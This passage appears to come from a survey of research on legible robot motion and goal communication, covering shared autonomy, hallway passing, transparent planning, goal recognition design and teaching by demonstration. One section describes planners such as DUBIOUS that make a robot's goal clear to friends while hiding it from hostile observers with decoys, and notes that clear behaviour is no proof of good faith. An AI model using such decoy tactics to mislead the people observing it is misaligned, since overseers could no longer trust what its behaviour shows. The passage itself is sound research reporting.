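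Both projects measured legibility with formulas and did not test their motion on people. The study of the cap had already shown that a motion's score on a formula can keep rising after people stop finding the motion clearer. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues ran their system on a real arm and list user studies as future work. Predictability also needs its own tests. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that a robot with an obvious goal can still surprise people if it jitters or abruptly changes its plan.

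### Showing a guess about the user's goal

Some robots take their goal from the user. People with motor impairments can steer a robot arm with a joystick while the arm infers which object they want and helps them reach it. It makes this inference as a passive observer usually would, by assuming the user is noisily rational. But if the arm takes the shortest path, the user often can't tell whether it has inferred the right object, and keeps steering to be safe.

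*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a robot arm move in a way that shows the user which object it has inferred they want. At each moment, the robot compares how likely a user would be to make a given movement if they wanted that object with how likely they would be to make it if they wanted the most similar alternative. It favours movements for which the ratio of the first to the second is high, balanced against progress towards the object. It also takes more control from the user as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the object.

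In a simulation with two targets close together, 20 people steered a dot with the program's assistance. Halfway through each trial, the simulation paused and they had to name the target the program had inferred. They were right in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, which is close to guessing, 96% with moderately legible assistance, and 99% with strongly legible assistance. People found the strong version more intuitive than the moderate one but did not rate working with it any higher, and some called it too assertive. In a second study, 15 people used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance cut their steering effort by 27% but made reaches take 12% longer, about 11 seconds instead of 10.

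Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. A clear movement towards the wrong box should let the user spot the mistake early. But the robot also takes more control when it is confident, so the mistake might be harder to correct.

How people correct a robot depends on its overall competence and the way it moves, as well as on the mistake it is making. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of trials, and it moved legibly, predictably or in a way that hid its goal. When the motion was legible or predictable, people were more sensitive to flaws in the competent robot's behaviour than in the incompetent one's. Overall, they tended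 to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and give unnecessary ones to the competent robot, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A robot that treats the lack of a correction as approval could therefore learn the wrong thing, even if its supervisor can see where it is going.

### Passing someone in a hallway

A robot that makes its goal clear may still not tell people what they need to know. When two people meet in a hallway, each needs to know on which side the other will pass, but cares little about where the other is headed. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested this in a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Forty-five people walked back and forth, placing stickers at each end, while a wheeled robot repeatedly came towards them.

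Each person met the robot under five control programs. One had no legibility term. Another made the robot's destination legible, as much earlier work on navigation had done. The other three showed the side on which the robot planned to pass. One chose a side at random and kept to it, one chose the side that the walker seemed less likely to take, and one, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever passing side was already emerging from the motion of the robot and the walker.

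For each encounter, the researchers measured how long before their closest point the walker and the robot had settled on courses that would keep them at least 0.8 metres apart. A longer time suggests that the walker understood the robot earlier. The researchers repeated the comparison using three of the five programs and another 45 people, who had to listen to a recorded passage and answer questions about it on a phone as they walked.

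| What the robot's motion showed | Attentive walkers (seconds) | Distracted walkers (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deliberately | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Its destination | 0.08 | Not tested |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 | Not tested |
| A passing side adapted to the walker | 1.16 | 1.78 |
| A passing side, by Social Momentum | 1.63 | 2.35 |

Showing the destination did not help, because the robot was travelling to the far end of a corridor and its destination was never in doubt. The most legible path was straight down the middle. Attentive walkers rated this robot the least competent of the five, at 4.62 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.75 for Social Momentum and 5.66 for the other adaptive program. They also changed speed most abruptly around it. The robot that chose a side at random did better than the one with no legibility term on both timing and smoothness, which suggests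 that an early signal helps even when the side is arbitrary. But people rated it no more competent, and some complained that it did not adapt to them.

Goyal and colleagues expected legible motion to help distracted walkers more than attentive ones. They found no evidence that it did, but distracted people kept most of the benefits to movement. They settled on a side earlier with both adaptive programs than with the program that had no legibility term, and walked more smoothly with Social Momentum. The two columns of the table are hard to compare because distracted people walked more slowly. Their ratings of the three robots did not differ significantly.

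As in the tea study, legible motion changed what people did, but they gave it little credit. Even the attentive walkers gave all five robots similar ratings when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going. That may have been the wrong question, since the useful signal was about how the robot would pass.

The timing analysis was exploratory, and the robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second. The adaptive programs also made the robot do more of the avoiding, so some of their advantage may come from giving people room rather than from any signal.

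Robots can also signal their intentions in other ways, some of which may be clearer than motion alone. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people online videos of a four-legged robot that was about to turn, yield, pass someone or start moving. Viewers predicted its next action correctly about 14% of the time when it gave no signal and 44% when it leaned, crouched or gestured. The figure was 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with written text. The comparison is a little unfair to motion, since the researchers had not optimised the movements for legibility, while the words announced the action. Viewers were also slightly less confident in their answers when the robot used body movements than when it gave no signal, even though they were right more often.

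## Planning sequences of actions that reveal or hide a goal

A reaching arm shows its goal through the shape of a single movement. In the many tasks made up of separate steps, such as fetching, stacking and delivering, an actor can show its goal by choosing which steps to take and in what order. MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) call this transparent planning in *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*. Unlike the actor in keyhole recognition, theirs knows about the observer and acts to change what the observer believes.

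An actor could also announce its goal, but MacNally and colleagues argue that announcements need a protocol both sides have learned, and that a person supervising a team of robots could not follow the robots if they all talked at once.

### Planning over what the observer believes

A transparent planner keeps track of the state of the world, as an ordinary planner does, and also of the probability that the observer gives to each goal. For each action it considers, it works out the new state and uses a method for recognising the goals of passive actors to work out the observer's new probabilities. It searches for the sequence of actions that keeps those probabilities closest, on average, to certainty about the true goal. Then it takes the first action and plans again. It stops once the true goal's probability exceeds every other goal's by at least one divided by the number of goals. With two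 goals, the true goal must reach a probability of 0.75, so a single step right would be enough on the grid from the earlier sections.

In an example from MacNally and colleagues, a robot has to spell BASH with lettered blocks, and the observer knows only that the word is BASH or HABS. Picking up the H and putting it on the table is an efficient first move for both words. The robot instead picks up the S, which is an efficient start only for BASH, and then builds ASH on top of the B block. The observer soon knows the word, but the B is now at the bottom, so the robot must take the tower apart to finish. The planner does not penalize the extra work because its only aim is to communicate. MacNally and colleagues suggest switching to an ordinary planner once the observer has understood.

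They tested the method on nine kinds of problem with simulated observers and counted the actions it took to convince each observer. The planner always assumed that the observer used Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula. When the observer did use it, the transparent planner needed between 44% and 85% as many actions as an ordinary planner. Another observer judged goals by counting landmarks, the actions that every plan for a goal must include. With this observer, the advantage disappeared in most kinds of problem, and in the computer intrusion problems the transparent planner took nearly twice as many actions as the ordinary one because its detours postponed the landmarks.

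MacNally and colleagues did not test the plans on people. They propose doing so, and would like to check whether people interpret the plans differently when they know the actor is communicating.

### When actions can fail

A Markov decision process is a standard model of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2020) adapts it into a legible Markov decision process, in which each state includes the observer's current belief and the reward is higher the closer that belief is to the truth. The observer assumes that the actor is noisily rational. The best action depends on what the observer already believes, so a gesture that is useful while the observer is in doubt may be pointless once the observer is sure.

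Their example also uses blocks, but one in ten attempts to put a block down fails, and the block falls on the table. The robot has to spell ARMS, and the other possible goal is RAMS. An efficient plan for either word begins by unstacking the S. The most legible plan for ARMS begins by putting the R on top of the A, which makes RAMS harder to reach.

Miura and Zilberstein point out that a maximally legible plan can be arbitrarily bad at the task itself. They imagine a driver going straight through a junction while an oncoming car waits to turn across her path. She can speed up to show that she will not yield. A planner that optimized only for legibility would keep going even if the car in front of her slowed down. To prevent this, they limit how much expected reward the actor may give up at each step, much like the cap on exaggerated arm movements.

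*Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021) reports initial evidence that people interpret legible behaviour of this kind better. Tracking beliefs can make planning very slow, and *Guess what I'm doing* (2022) offers a method for uncertain settings that needs less computation.

### Legible plans from ordinary planners

In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) use an existing planner, rather than building a special one, to generate up to 200 different plans that all reach the goal. They score each plan by how close the observer's belief is to the truth, averaged over the plan's steps, minus a penalty for length, and pick the plan with the highest score. An actor that follows one of these plans always finishes the task, unlike the robot that built ASH.

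They also let the observer's understanding of the task differ from the actor's. In their example, a robot searches a building for survivors while a commander follows it on a map that does not show some obstacles the robot has detected. The robot therefore chooses a route that looks clear on the map, even though the route goes over some of those obstacles.

The tests used a simulated observer and ten problems in each of nine domains, with four possible goals per problem. The table compares the chosen plan with the shortest plan in five of those domains, for an observer who saw every action.

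| Domain | Legibility, no length penalty | Plan length, no length penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Plan length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 times | 3.21 times | 1.43 times | 1.17 times |
| Blocks | 2.44 times | 6.24 times | 1.24 times | 2.54 times |
| Kitchen | 1.43 times | 1.26 times | 1.16 times | 1.11 times |
| Grid | 1.03 times | 1.35 times | 1.00 times | 1.22 times |
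| Intrusion detection | 1.00 times | 1.00 times | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |

The method found very long plans for blocks and logistics because an actor there can repeat a loop of actions and raise the score each time. A larger penalty removed nearly all the extra length and nearly all the gain in legibility in every domain. When Persiani and Hellström hid 80% of the information about the actions from the observer, the gain fell from 3.08 to 1.15 in logistics but rose from nothing to 1.16 in intrusion detection. They conclude that the gain for a given task is hard to predict, and they leave tests with people for later.

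### Changing the environment

All these methods need an actor who cooperates. Goal recognition design changes the actor's environment so that even someone who ignores the observer reveals her goal early. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) introduced it in *Goal Recognition Design*, using an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic flights and one for international. As in the grid with goals A and B, a passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before she has to turn.

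Their measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the length of the longest series of steps that could begin a shortest route to more than one goal. This is the greatest number of steps an actor can take before her goal must become clear. In the airport hall it is four. One barrier just ahead of the entrance can reduce it to zero because, like the obstacle on the grid, it makes every passenger on a shortest route turn immediately. Both gates are still six steps away. Keren and colleagues allow only changes that leave every goal as close as before, and among equally good changes they prefer the one that blocks the fewest moves.

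A planner can avoid comparing every shortest route, which would take too long in a large problem, by moving two imaginary actors, one for each goal, and counting each step they take together as slightly less than a full step. The reduction is too small to make a detour worthwhile, so the planner keeps them together for as long as their shortest routes allow. The measure is the number of steps they take before they part. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for each pair and keeps the largest result.

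Keren and colleagues search for useful barriers by blocking only moves on the longest ambiguous routes, since blocking any other move cannot lower the measure. With a limit of half an hour per problem, this search found an improvement in 47% of one set of grid problems but only 9% of the block-spelling problems.

The 2014 version assumes that people take shortest routes. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) let them take up to two extra steps. The measure for the hall then rises from four to six, and the single barrier no longer helps, because a passenger can step right, go up one, return to the middle and continue as before. It takes three barriers to bring the measure back to zero.

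Keren and colleagues place their method in the keyhole setting. But their measure describes the worst case, so it also gives the longest time an actor can deliberately hide her goal without taking a longer route. In the original hall, a passenger can keep the observer in doubt for four steps this way. With the barrier in place, she has to take a longer route to hide her goal for that long.

The method can help the person whose goals it makes easier to recognize. Keren and colleagues suggest rearranging the furniture in the home of someone with a disability so that a monitoring system notices early if he is heading for a hot oven. The method could equally be used to make people's goals easier to recognize without their knowledge.

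### Friends and opponents watching together

An actor may want one observer to recognise its goal and another to mistake it. A footballer who feints, for example, hopes to fool a defender while still signalling to a teammate. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) presents a method of planning for both observers at once by using differences in what they can perceive.

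In their example, a truck has to deliver two packages. Factories A and B hold two packages each, so there are six possible pairs. A friendly observer has a database of barcodes that shows which factory a package came from, though not which package it is. An opponent cannot tell the packages apart. If the truck loads one package from each factory, the friend is left with four possible pairs and the opponent with six. If it loads both from factory A, the friend knows which packages they are, but the opponent still has six possibilities. The opponent's sensors would register the same thing whichever pair the truck loaded, so even an opponent who knew about the trick would learn nothing.

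Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by taking the number of goals the opponent still thinks possible, subtracting the number the friend does, and dividing by the largest possible difference. Loading one package from each factory scores (6 − 4) ÷ 5, or 0.4, and loading both from A scores 1. On three harder sets of problems, with five possible goals each, their plans averaged between 0.24 and 0.36. The method requires the actor to know what each observer can perceive. If both observers perceive the same things, every plan scores zero.

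A moving robot may be able to reveal its goal to some observers and hide it from others because they see different areas. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, give each observer a region of view and a number from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). Their planner, DUBIOUS, looks for a path that is legible to friendly observers and illegible to hostile ones. To hide its goal from a hostile observer, the robot can head for a decoy goal and turn away late, or it can stay out of the observer's sight.

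In one simulation, a friendly and a hostile observer had partly overlapping views. The straight path had a legibility score of 0.44 for both. The path that used a decoy scored 0.54 for the friend and 0.29 for the opponent. The path that stayed entirely out of the opponent's view also scored 0.54 for the friend. When a mildly hostile observer could see everything the friend could, trying to mislead that observer also lowered the friend's score, from 0.43 to 0.39.

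What friends can see matters even when no one else is watching. When a friend could see only part of the room, a path planned as if he could see all of it scored 0.33, worse than the straight path's 0.44, because its wide curve took the robot away from the area he could see. The planner that allowed for his limited view scored 0.45, only slightly better than the straight path. Yammanuru and colleagues tested simulated observers who stay still and do not learn, and note that a real opponent might recognise a trick after seeing it repeatedly.

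### Why clear behaviour is not proof of good faith

DUBIOUS uses the same model of the observer to reveal a goal and to hide it. Its legibility score is the one used for arm movements. Its illegibility score replaces the probability of the true goal, p, with 1 − p, so the two scores always add up to one. To mislead the observer, the planner replaces the true goal with a decoy and raises the decoy's probability in the same way. MacNally and colleagues also expected that hiding a goal would mostly mean having the planner aim for a different observer belief, although they found it hard to think of a meaningful case in which the observer is entirely passive.

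A method for making a robot's goal clear therefore needs few changes to make a false goal look clear. On the grid, an honest actor heading for A and a deceiver heading for B may both begin with two steps right, and the observer cannot tell from those steps which of them he is watching. Until the deceiver turns back, the observer has to rely on other evidence, such as what the actor would gain by misleading him or whether her earlier signals were true.

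### Showing a belief about someone else's goal

A robot arm that helps a person steer takes its goal from her, so the goal it can reveal is its belief about what she wants. Liu and colleagues also use one model twice, in this case a model of the user. For each object she might want, the model gives the probability of every joystick movement she could make. The robot applies the model to her steering to infer the object, and then to its own possible movements to judge which would show her its guess. In effect, the method assumes that she will interpret the robot's movements the same way it interprets hers.

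The arm's movement combines the user's steering with the robot's. The user's share starts at 60% and can fall to 20%, but the robot takes more control only once its confidence passes 60%. If she lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely, so she can hand over the task once she sees that it has inferred her goal.

Halfway through each trial in the simulation, participants also said whether the robot had understood their intention. They said yes in 38% of trials with ordinary assistance, 96% with moderately legible assistance and 99% with strongly legible assistance. They rated the intuitiveness of the three versions at 3.9, 6.7 and 8.35 on a ten-point scale. Legible assistance cut their steering effort by about 47%, a larger drop than on the real arm.

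Participants who used the real arm rated legible assistance at 8.25 for intuitiveness and 8.17 for collaboration, compared with 5.08 and 5.28 for ordinary assistance. The two ratings correlated at 0.93, and Liu and colleagues conclude that people collaborate well with a robot mainly because they feel it understands them. But each person gave both ratings together after every trial, so a general impression of the robot could explain much of the correlation.

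Once the user can see which goal the robot has inferred, her steering may change too. If the arm heads for the wrong box, she may push the joystick harder than she needs to, or further to one side, to correct it. The robot's model still treats the push as ordinary steering by someone trying to reach an object with little effort. With two boxes this probably does little harm, since a push away from one is usually a push towards the other. On a crowded table, which Liu and colleagues did not test, an exaggerated push away from the wrong object could point to a third one that she does not want either.

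## Choosing a demonstration in order to teach

A legible path shows an observer where the actor is going. A teacher usually has to convey more, because the learner will use the lesson later and elsewhere. For example, someone who crosses a lawn to show a visitor that he may walk on the grass hopes the visitor will remember this at the next lawn. *Showing versus Doing* models teaching as a choice among whole paths. The teacher works out what a literal observer would conclude from each path and favours the paths that would lead him to the true reward function.

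### From examples to paths

The idea comes from research on teaching with examples. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, proposed that a teacher tends to pick the examples that would make a learner most confident of the right idea:

chance of choosing an example ∝ (probability the learner then gives to the right idea)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the better examples. To teach even numbers, she could offer 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. Both sets are true examples, but a learner who sees the first will probably think she means the number 2. With α at zero, she picks at random from the true examples. With α at 1, she picks each in proportion to how confident it would make the learner in the right idea, and with a very large α she always picks the best one. A moderate value makes sense for a teacher who cannot be sure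 how the learner thinks.

Shafto and colleagues tested the formula with a game in which 18 students looked at a rectangle and marked points inside or outside it to help someone else guess its position. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest the edge, whereas random marking would have spread the points evenly. Points in those places rule out the most wrong rectangles.

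*Showing versus Doing* replaces examples with paths and ideas with reward functions:

chance of showing a path ∝ (probability a literal observer gives to the true reward function after seeing the path)^α

The observer reasons as a passive observer does, starting from even odds and applying noisy rationality to each move.

Shafto and colleagues assume that the learner knows the teacher is helping him and that the teacher takes this into account, so they solve the teacher's and learner's formulas together. In *Showing versus Doing*, the teacher plans for a learner who doesn't know she is teaching. The formula also has no penalty for effort, so to keep the teacher from wandering forever, the program considers only paths that are below a maximum length and that someone merely doing the task might conceivably take.

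### Two equally short routes

The paper's smallest example is a grid three squares wide and two high. The actor starts in the middle of the bottom row. Goal X is in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right, and the walk ends when she enters either. She can reach X by going up and then left, or left and then up.

Suppose, for illustration, that the observer expects her to move in a random direction one time in five and otherwise to follow a shortest route, choosing with equal probability if there are two. Each move then has a probability of 0.85 if it is the only good one, 0.45 if it is one of two good ones, and 0.05 if it is a mistake.

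| Path | Probability if she wants X | Probability if she wants Y | Observer's probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, then left | 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.383 | 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.023 | 0.94 |
| Left, then up | 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.383 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.003 | 0.99 |

Someone who only wants to reach X is equally likely to take either route. But someone who wanted Y would make one mistake by going up and then left, and two by going left and then up. Going left first is therefore better evidence for X, and *Showing versus Doing* proves that a showing actor always favours it under two common models of noise. With these numbers, she picks it over the other route 51% of the time when α is 1 and 73% when α is 20.

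The result depends on the observer judging each move separately. The calculation used for the larger grid in earlier sections compares total costs, so the observer ends up equally sure of the goal after either shortest route to A. A teacher who cared only about the observer's final belief would have no reason to prefer one route. The legibility score does distinguish the two, but only because it is higher when the observer recognizes the goal earlier.

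### What people do when they are showing

In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group had to show the goal to a partner who did not know where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did. For two of the goals, one route indicated the goal more clearly than the other. The group showing the goal took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the group that only had to reach it. The group showing the goal did this even though anyone who saw the whole path would see which goal it ended at.

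On the way to the third goal, people who were showing also changed direction more than once on 0.83 trials, against 0.26 for people who were not showing. The model predicts no such difference. The researchers suggest that the people showing may have been trying to look as if they were heading straight for the goal, which is hard on a grid without diagonal moves.

The second experiment comes closer to ordinary teaching, because the lesson was useful on other grids. Players crossed a grid to a yellow goal. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. All the players knew which colours were safe. Half of them also knew that a partner would watch their path and then have to cross a different grid.

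The 58 people in the analysis behaved much as the model predicts. Those who were doing took efficient routes. Those who were showing visited a more even mix of safe colours and tended to stay on coloured tiles when they could have stepped onto white ones. They also went back over tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those who were doing. Going back does little to help someone reach the goal, but repeatedly stepping onto an orange tile shows that they don't mind orange. The standard planning model could not explain this behaviour even when the researchers let it act more randomly, so the extra steps were not just carelessness.

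The researchers then gave the paths to a standard algorithm for inferring reward functions, which assumes that the person it learns from is only doing the task. The algorithm came closer to the true reward function when it learned from people who were showing. This result is a useful check on the theory because the algorithm could give each colour any penalty, rather than choosing from the model's list of eight possibilities. It also suggests that people can teach an existing system that works as a literal observer.

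However, players in this task lost no points for extra steps, and the two groups won about the same number of points. The experiment shows that people choose informative paths when doing so takes little more than extra time, but it did not measure how much they would give up to be understood.

### Weighing the lesson against the task

A father tying his daughter's shoes wants the shoes tied and also wants her to learn how to tie them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, put both aims into one plan. Their teacher keeps track of what a literal observer believes and values each move as follows:

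value of a move = practical reward + w × (rise in the observer's probability of the truth) + value of the best moves after it

The weight w measures how much the teacher cares about the lesson. If w is zero, she only does the task. In the simulations of the coloured tiles, w was 10. Raising the observer's probability of the right answer from one in eight to certainty was therefore worth 8.75 points, nearly as much as the 10 points for reaching the goal.

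The teacher gets credit only for the rise in the observer's belief, so her total credit over a path is his final probability minus his first one, apart from a small discount for delay. Once he is sure, another loop gives her no more credit, unlike in the plans that Persiani and Hellström generated.

Ho and colleagues tested the fuller model on the coloured tiles. The design and the number of people match the earlier experiment, so this seems to be a new analysis of it and should not count as a replication. Ordinary planning was enough to explain the people who were doing the task, but not those who were showing it. The average fitted weight on the lesson was 5.31 for showing and 2.55 for doing. The weight for doing would ideally be zero, but the fitting did not allow negative weights, so any noise in people's routes would push the average up.

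Their other demonstration experiment was new, and showing could lose players points. Eighty people crossed grids to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for every step and 10 for every red tile. Green tiles could make a player jump over the next tile. On some rounds they were strong and worked three times in four, and on others they were weak and worked one time in four. All the players knew which kind they had. Those who were showing also had to convey it to a partner, and won or lost 50 points depending on whether the partner got it right.

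A player could jump many times and let her partner count the successes, or she could try to jump over a red tile. Ignoring any steps it saves, that attempt loses 2.5 points on average if the tiles are strong and 7.5 if they are weak, so a player who tries it probably believes they are strong. Her partner can learn this even if the jump fails, as long as he considers what she was trying to do. If he only tracks outcomes, a jump over a red tile teaches him no more than a safe jump, and she has no reason to take the risk.

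This let Ho and colleagues test what kind of observer people have in mind when they teach. People who were showing jumped about 0.7 more times a round than people who were doing, and the odds that any given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. A model teacher that planned for an observer of outcomes also jumped more, but did not take more risks. So people seem to assume when they teach that the learner will read their intentions, and they accept some extra risk to make use of that.

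The teaching model also fitted somewhat better than the ordinary planning model for people who were only doing the task, so not all of the improvement in fit comes from teaching. The improvement was much larger for people who were showing the task, and their average weight on the lesson was 5.68, compared with 1.49 for people who were only doing it.

Ho and colleagues had 320 other people watch the recorded paths and judge whether the green tiles were strong or weak. The odds of a correct answer more than doubled when the player had been trying to teach. Knowing that the player was trying to teach made no difference to the watchers, although it had helped slightly in the coloured-tile task. Ho and colleagues suggest that the watchers' interpretation could add little because there were only two possible answers and the demonstrations differed so much in quality.

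### Teaching a particular learner

In these models, every learner starts with the same beliefs, and the teacher knows them. Real learners differ, and people adjust to them. *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) starts from an earlier study of children. In that study, a child who had seen another child play with a similar toy demonstrated only part of what the new toy did. If the other child had no such experience, the demonstration covered everything.

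Computer scientists study a related problem under the name of machine teaching, which means finding the smallest teaching signal that gets the learner the most reward. The teacher in such work normally knows the learner's goal. Grislain and colleagues built a simulated teacher that has to work it out. The teacher first watches the learner move around a simple grid and infers what it is after and how far it can see. For each demonstration it could give in a harder grid, the teacher then predicts how well such a learner would do afterwards, and subtracts a cost that grows with the demonstration's length:

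value of a demonstration = learner's expected reward afterwards − cost of giving it

A learner that can see most of the grid may need only a short demonstration or none, while a short-sighted one may need to be shown where several objects are. In simulations, learners did better with this teacher than with teachers that ignored differences between learners. The advantage grew when the teacher had watched the learner for longer or started with a more accurate idea of how it behaves.

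The teacher first does ordinary keyhole recognition, since the learner in the simple grid is only pursuing its goal. The teacher then chooses a demonstration to show the learner. If the recognition is wrong, the demonstration will suit a different learner.

### Demonstrations compared with words

Many lessons are easier to explain in words than to demonstrate. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared the two ways of teaching in an online game. A learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, which added or subtracted points. The teacher could see what each object was worth and, after each round, either sent chat messages or played the same round while the learner watched. Only some teachers could also see the colours and shapes on the learner's screen. The table shows the average score after ten rounds.

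| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Player who could see the values | 168 |
| Demonstration, teacher could not see colours and shapes | 105 |
| Words, teacher could see colours and shapes | 100 |
| Demonstration, teacher could see colours and shapes | 98 |
| Words, teacher could not see colours and shapes | 59 |
| Player with no teacher | 59 |

When the teacher and learner did not see the same things, verbal teaching was no better than no teaching. A teacher who could see colours might say that pink was valuable, but one who could not had to say something like "top left corner is the best", which did not help on the next screen. Demonstrations still worked because the learner could see the colours of the objects the teacher collected.

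In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied the difficulty of the rule that determined an object's value. In the simplest version, the value depended on one feature, so that all blue objects were good, for instance. In the hardest, it depended on a complicated combination of colour, shape and fill. Among 208 pairs, learners understood the rule more accurately when their teachers used words than when they gave demonstrations, and this advantage grew as the rules became harder. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. For example, a learner who saw the teacher collect mostly triangles might decide that all triangles were good.

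A second experiment with 284 pairs again hid the features from some teachers. This made teaching by words much less effective but hardly affected teaching by demonstration. Sumers and colleagues conclude that words can state a general rule if both people have names for its parts, while a demonstration gives only instances, from which the learner must work out the rule. The participants' ratings fit this conclusion. For the moderately hard rule, people who taught by demonstration rated the game easy, while their learners rated it hard.

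The rules in these studies are unusually easy to put into words, since they are short logical combinations of features that everyone can name. Sumers and colleagues point out that demonstration is common in teaching dance, cooking and surgery, even though these fields have large vocabularies. Outside the laboratory, teachers can also talk while they demonstrate, which neither study allowed.

### Where human teachers fall short

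In the 2023 study, 75% of the demonstrations achieved the highest possible score for the round, so most teachers taught by doing rather than showing. They would have lost nothing by showing, at least in the earlier version of the game, where the demonstrator's score did not count and the instructions left teachers free to pick up bad objects to make a point. Most of them still played for the best score, and there was no clear teaching strategy in the rounds where they did not.

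This is hard to reconcile with the coloured-tile experiment, where people looped and lingered to get their lesson across. The tasks may explain the difference. An efficient walk across the tiles can avoid most of the colours and so reveal little about them, whereas a player who collects as many good objects as possible already gives several examples. The game also allowed only eight seconds a round, which left little time to plan what a learner would infer. People evidently do not always search for the most informative demonstration, although the formula assumes they do.

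The formula also assumes that the teacher knows which ideas the learner is considering. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues gave adults a simple teaching task. The adults failed at it, though they reported high confidence that they had taught well. Their examples met the standard of a rational teacher but did not address the possibilities that a newcomer finds plausible. Aboody and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the teachers' picture of the learner, not to how they chose examples. The actor on the larger grid who overlooked goal C made the same kind of mistake.

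A learner can help by showing what it has and has not understood. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, studied people teaching a computer program how to sort cards into two bins. Suppose the rule is that red cards go in the first bin and blue cards in the second. Each card also has a shape, a number and a fill, so a teacher should choose cards that show these don't matter. The researchers expected people to keep placing typical red and blue cards, and to assume that the program had understood more than it had.

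Their program models what the teacher thinks it has learned. When this seems to differ from what it has actually learned, the program reports both, for example by telling the teacher that she seems to want it to learn that shape matters, but that fill is still possible. The researchers had thirty people teach this program and two others that reported only their own uncertainty. After two-part feedback from the first program, the next card people placed was closer to the most informative one available than after two-part feedback from either of the others.

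People also rated the program's feedback as more useful (3.62, against 3.14 for each of the other two), but they did not finish their lessons significantly faster. Callaghan and colleagues attribute this partly to the task being simple. Many participants wrote that the three programs were equally easy to teach or they could not tell them apart, so the feedback seems to have improved their teaching largely without their noticing.

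## How people change their movements for learners and partners

The teachers in the experiments so far communicated mainly through their choice of steps, such as which tiles to cross. Someone showing a baby how to use a rattle has little choice of steps, because she has to shake it, but she can vary how fast she shakes it, how close to the baby, and how many times. People make similar changes when they work with a partner. Two people carrying a table can't discuss every turn, so one may push a little harder in the direction she wants to go. Psychologists have mostly studied the changes people make for learners separately from those they make for partners.

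### Showing an object to a baby

Adults exaggerate, repeat and simplify their movements when they show actions to infants, a pattern called motionese. In *Evidence for 'motionese'*, Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn (2002) filmed mothers showing five unusual objects either to their own infant or to an adult they knew. Raters scored eight aspects of the mothers' behaviour and gave the infant demonstrations higher ratings on six, including closeness, range of motion, repetition, simplicity and enthusiasm. They found no difference in speed. Rutherford and Przednowek (2012) found a similar pattern in both mothers and fathers, but their raters judged the infant demonstrations to be slower.

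A rating of a whole session can miss a change that affects only some actions. Van Schaik, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Motion tracking of parents' infant‐ versus adult‐directed actions*, therefore tracked the index fingers of 40 parents as they showed four plastic cylinders to their 14-month-olds and to two adults. The cylinders looked the same except for their colour, but one rattled when shaken, one made a sound when twisted, one lit up when pressed, and one pulled apart. One adult was the experimenter, who knew the objects, and the other was an actor who pretended never to have seen them.

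On average, parents demonstrated the shaking toy to their infants 2.2 times, the twisting toy 4.1 times, the pressing toy 5.6 times and the pulling toy 1.8 times. They usually gave adults one demonstration of each. Parents also held every object closer to the infant than to either adult, and generally let the infant see or hear the effect for longer.

How parents changed the size and speed of their movements for infants depended on the object. They made larger movements when shaking the rattle and moved more slowly with the two toys that made sounds. But they reached for the pressing toy faster when showing it to the infant than to the experimenter. *InCHORRRuS* (2025), a review of how adults communicate with infants, still describes motionese as larger and slower movement, which seems too general.

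Parents moved in much the same way for the adult who seemed ignorant of the objects as for the one who knew them. If they were adjusting only to what the learner didn't know, they should have treated these two adults differently. However, an adult needs to see such a simple action only once, and the actor made remarks like "aha" to show understanding. The parents were probably responding to infants' particular traits, such as limited attention and motor skills.

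### Changes as children grow

If motionese responds to the learner's abilities, it should change with age. In *Which "motionese" parameters change with children's age?*, Rohlfing, Vollmer and colleagues (2022) filmed parents as they showed first their child and then another adult how to stack cups, put blocks on poles and put rings in a box. A program tracked the parents' hands. The table gives averages from 84 parents, first for the child and then for the adult.

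| Measure | Child aged 8–11 months | Child aged 12–23 months | Child aged 24–30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
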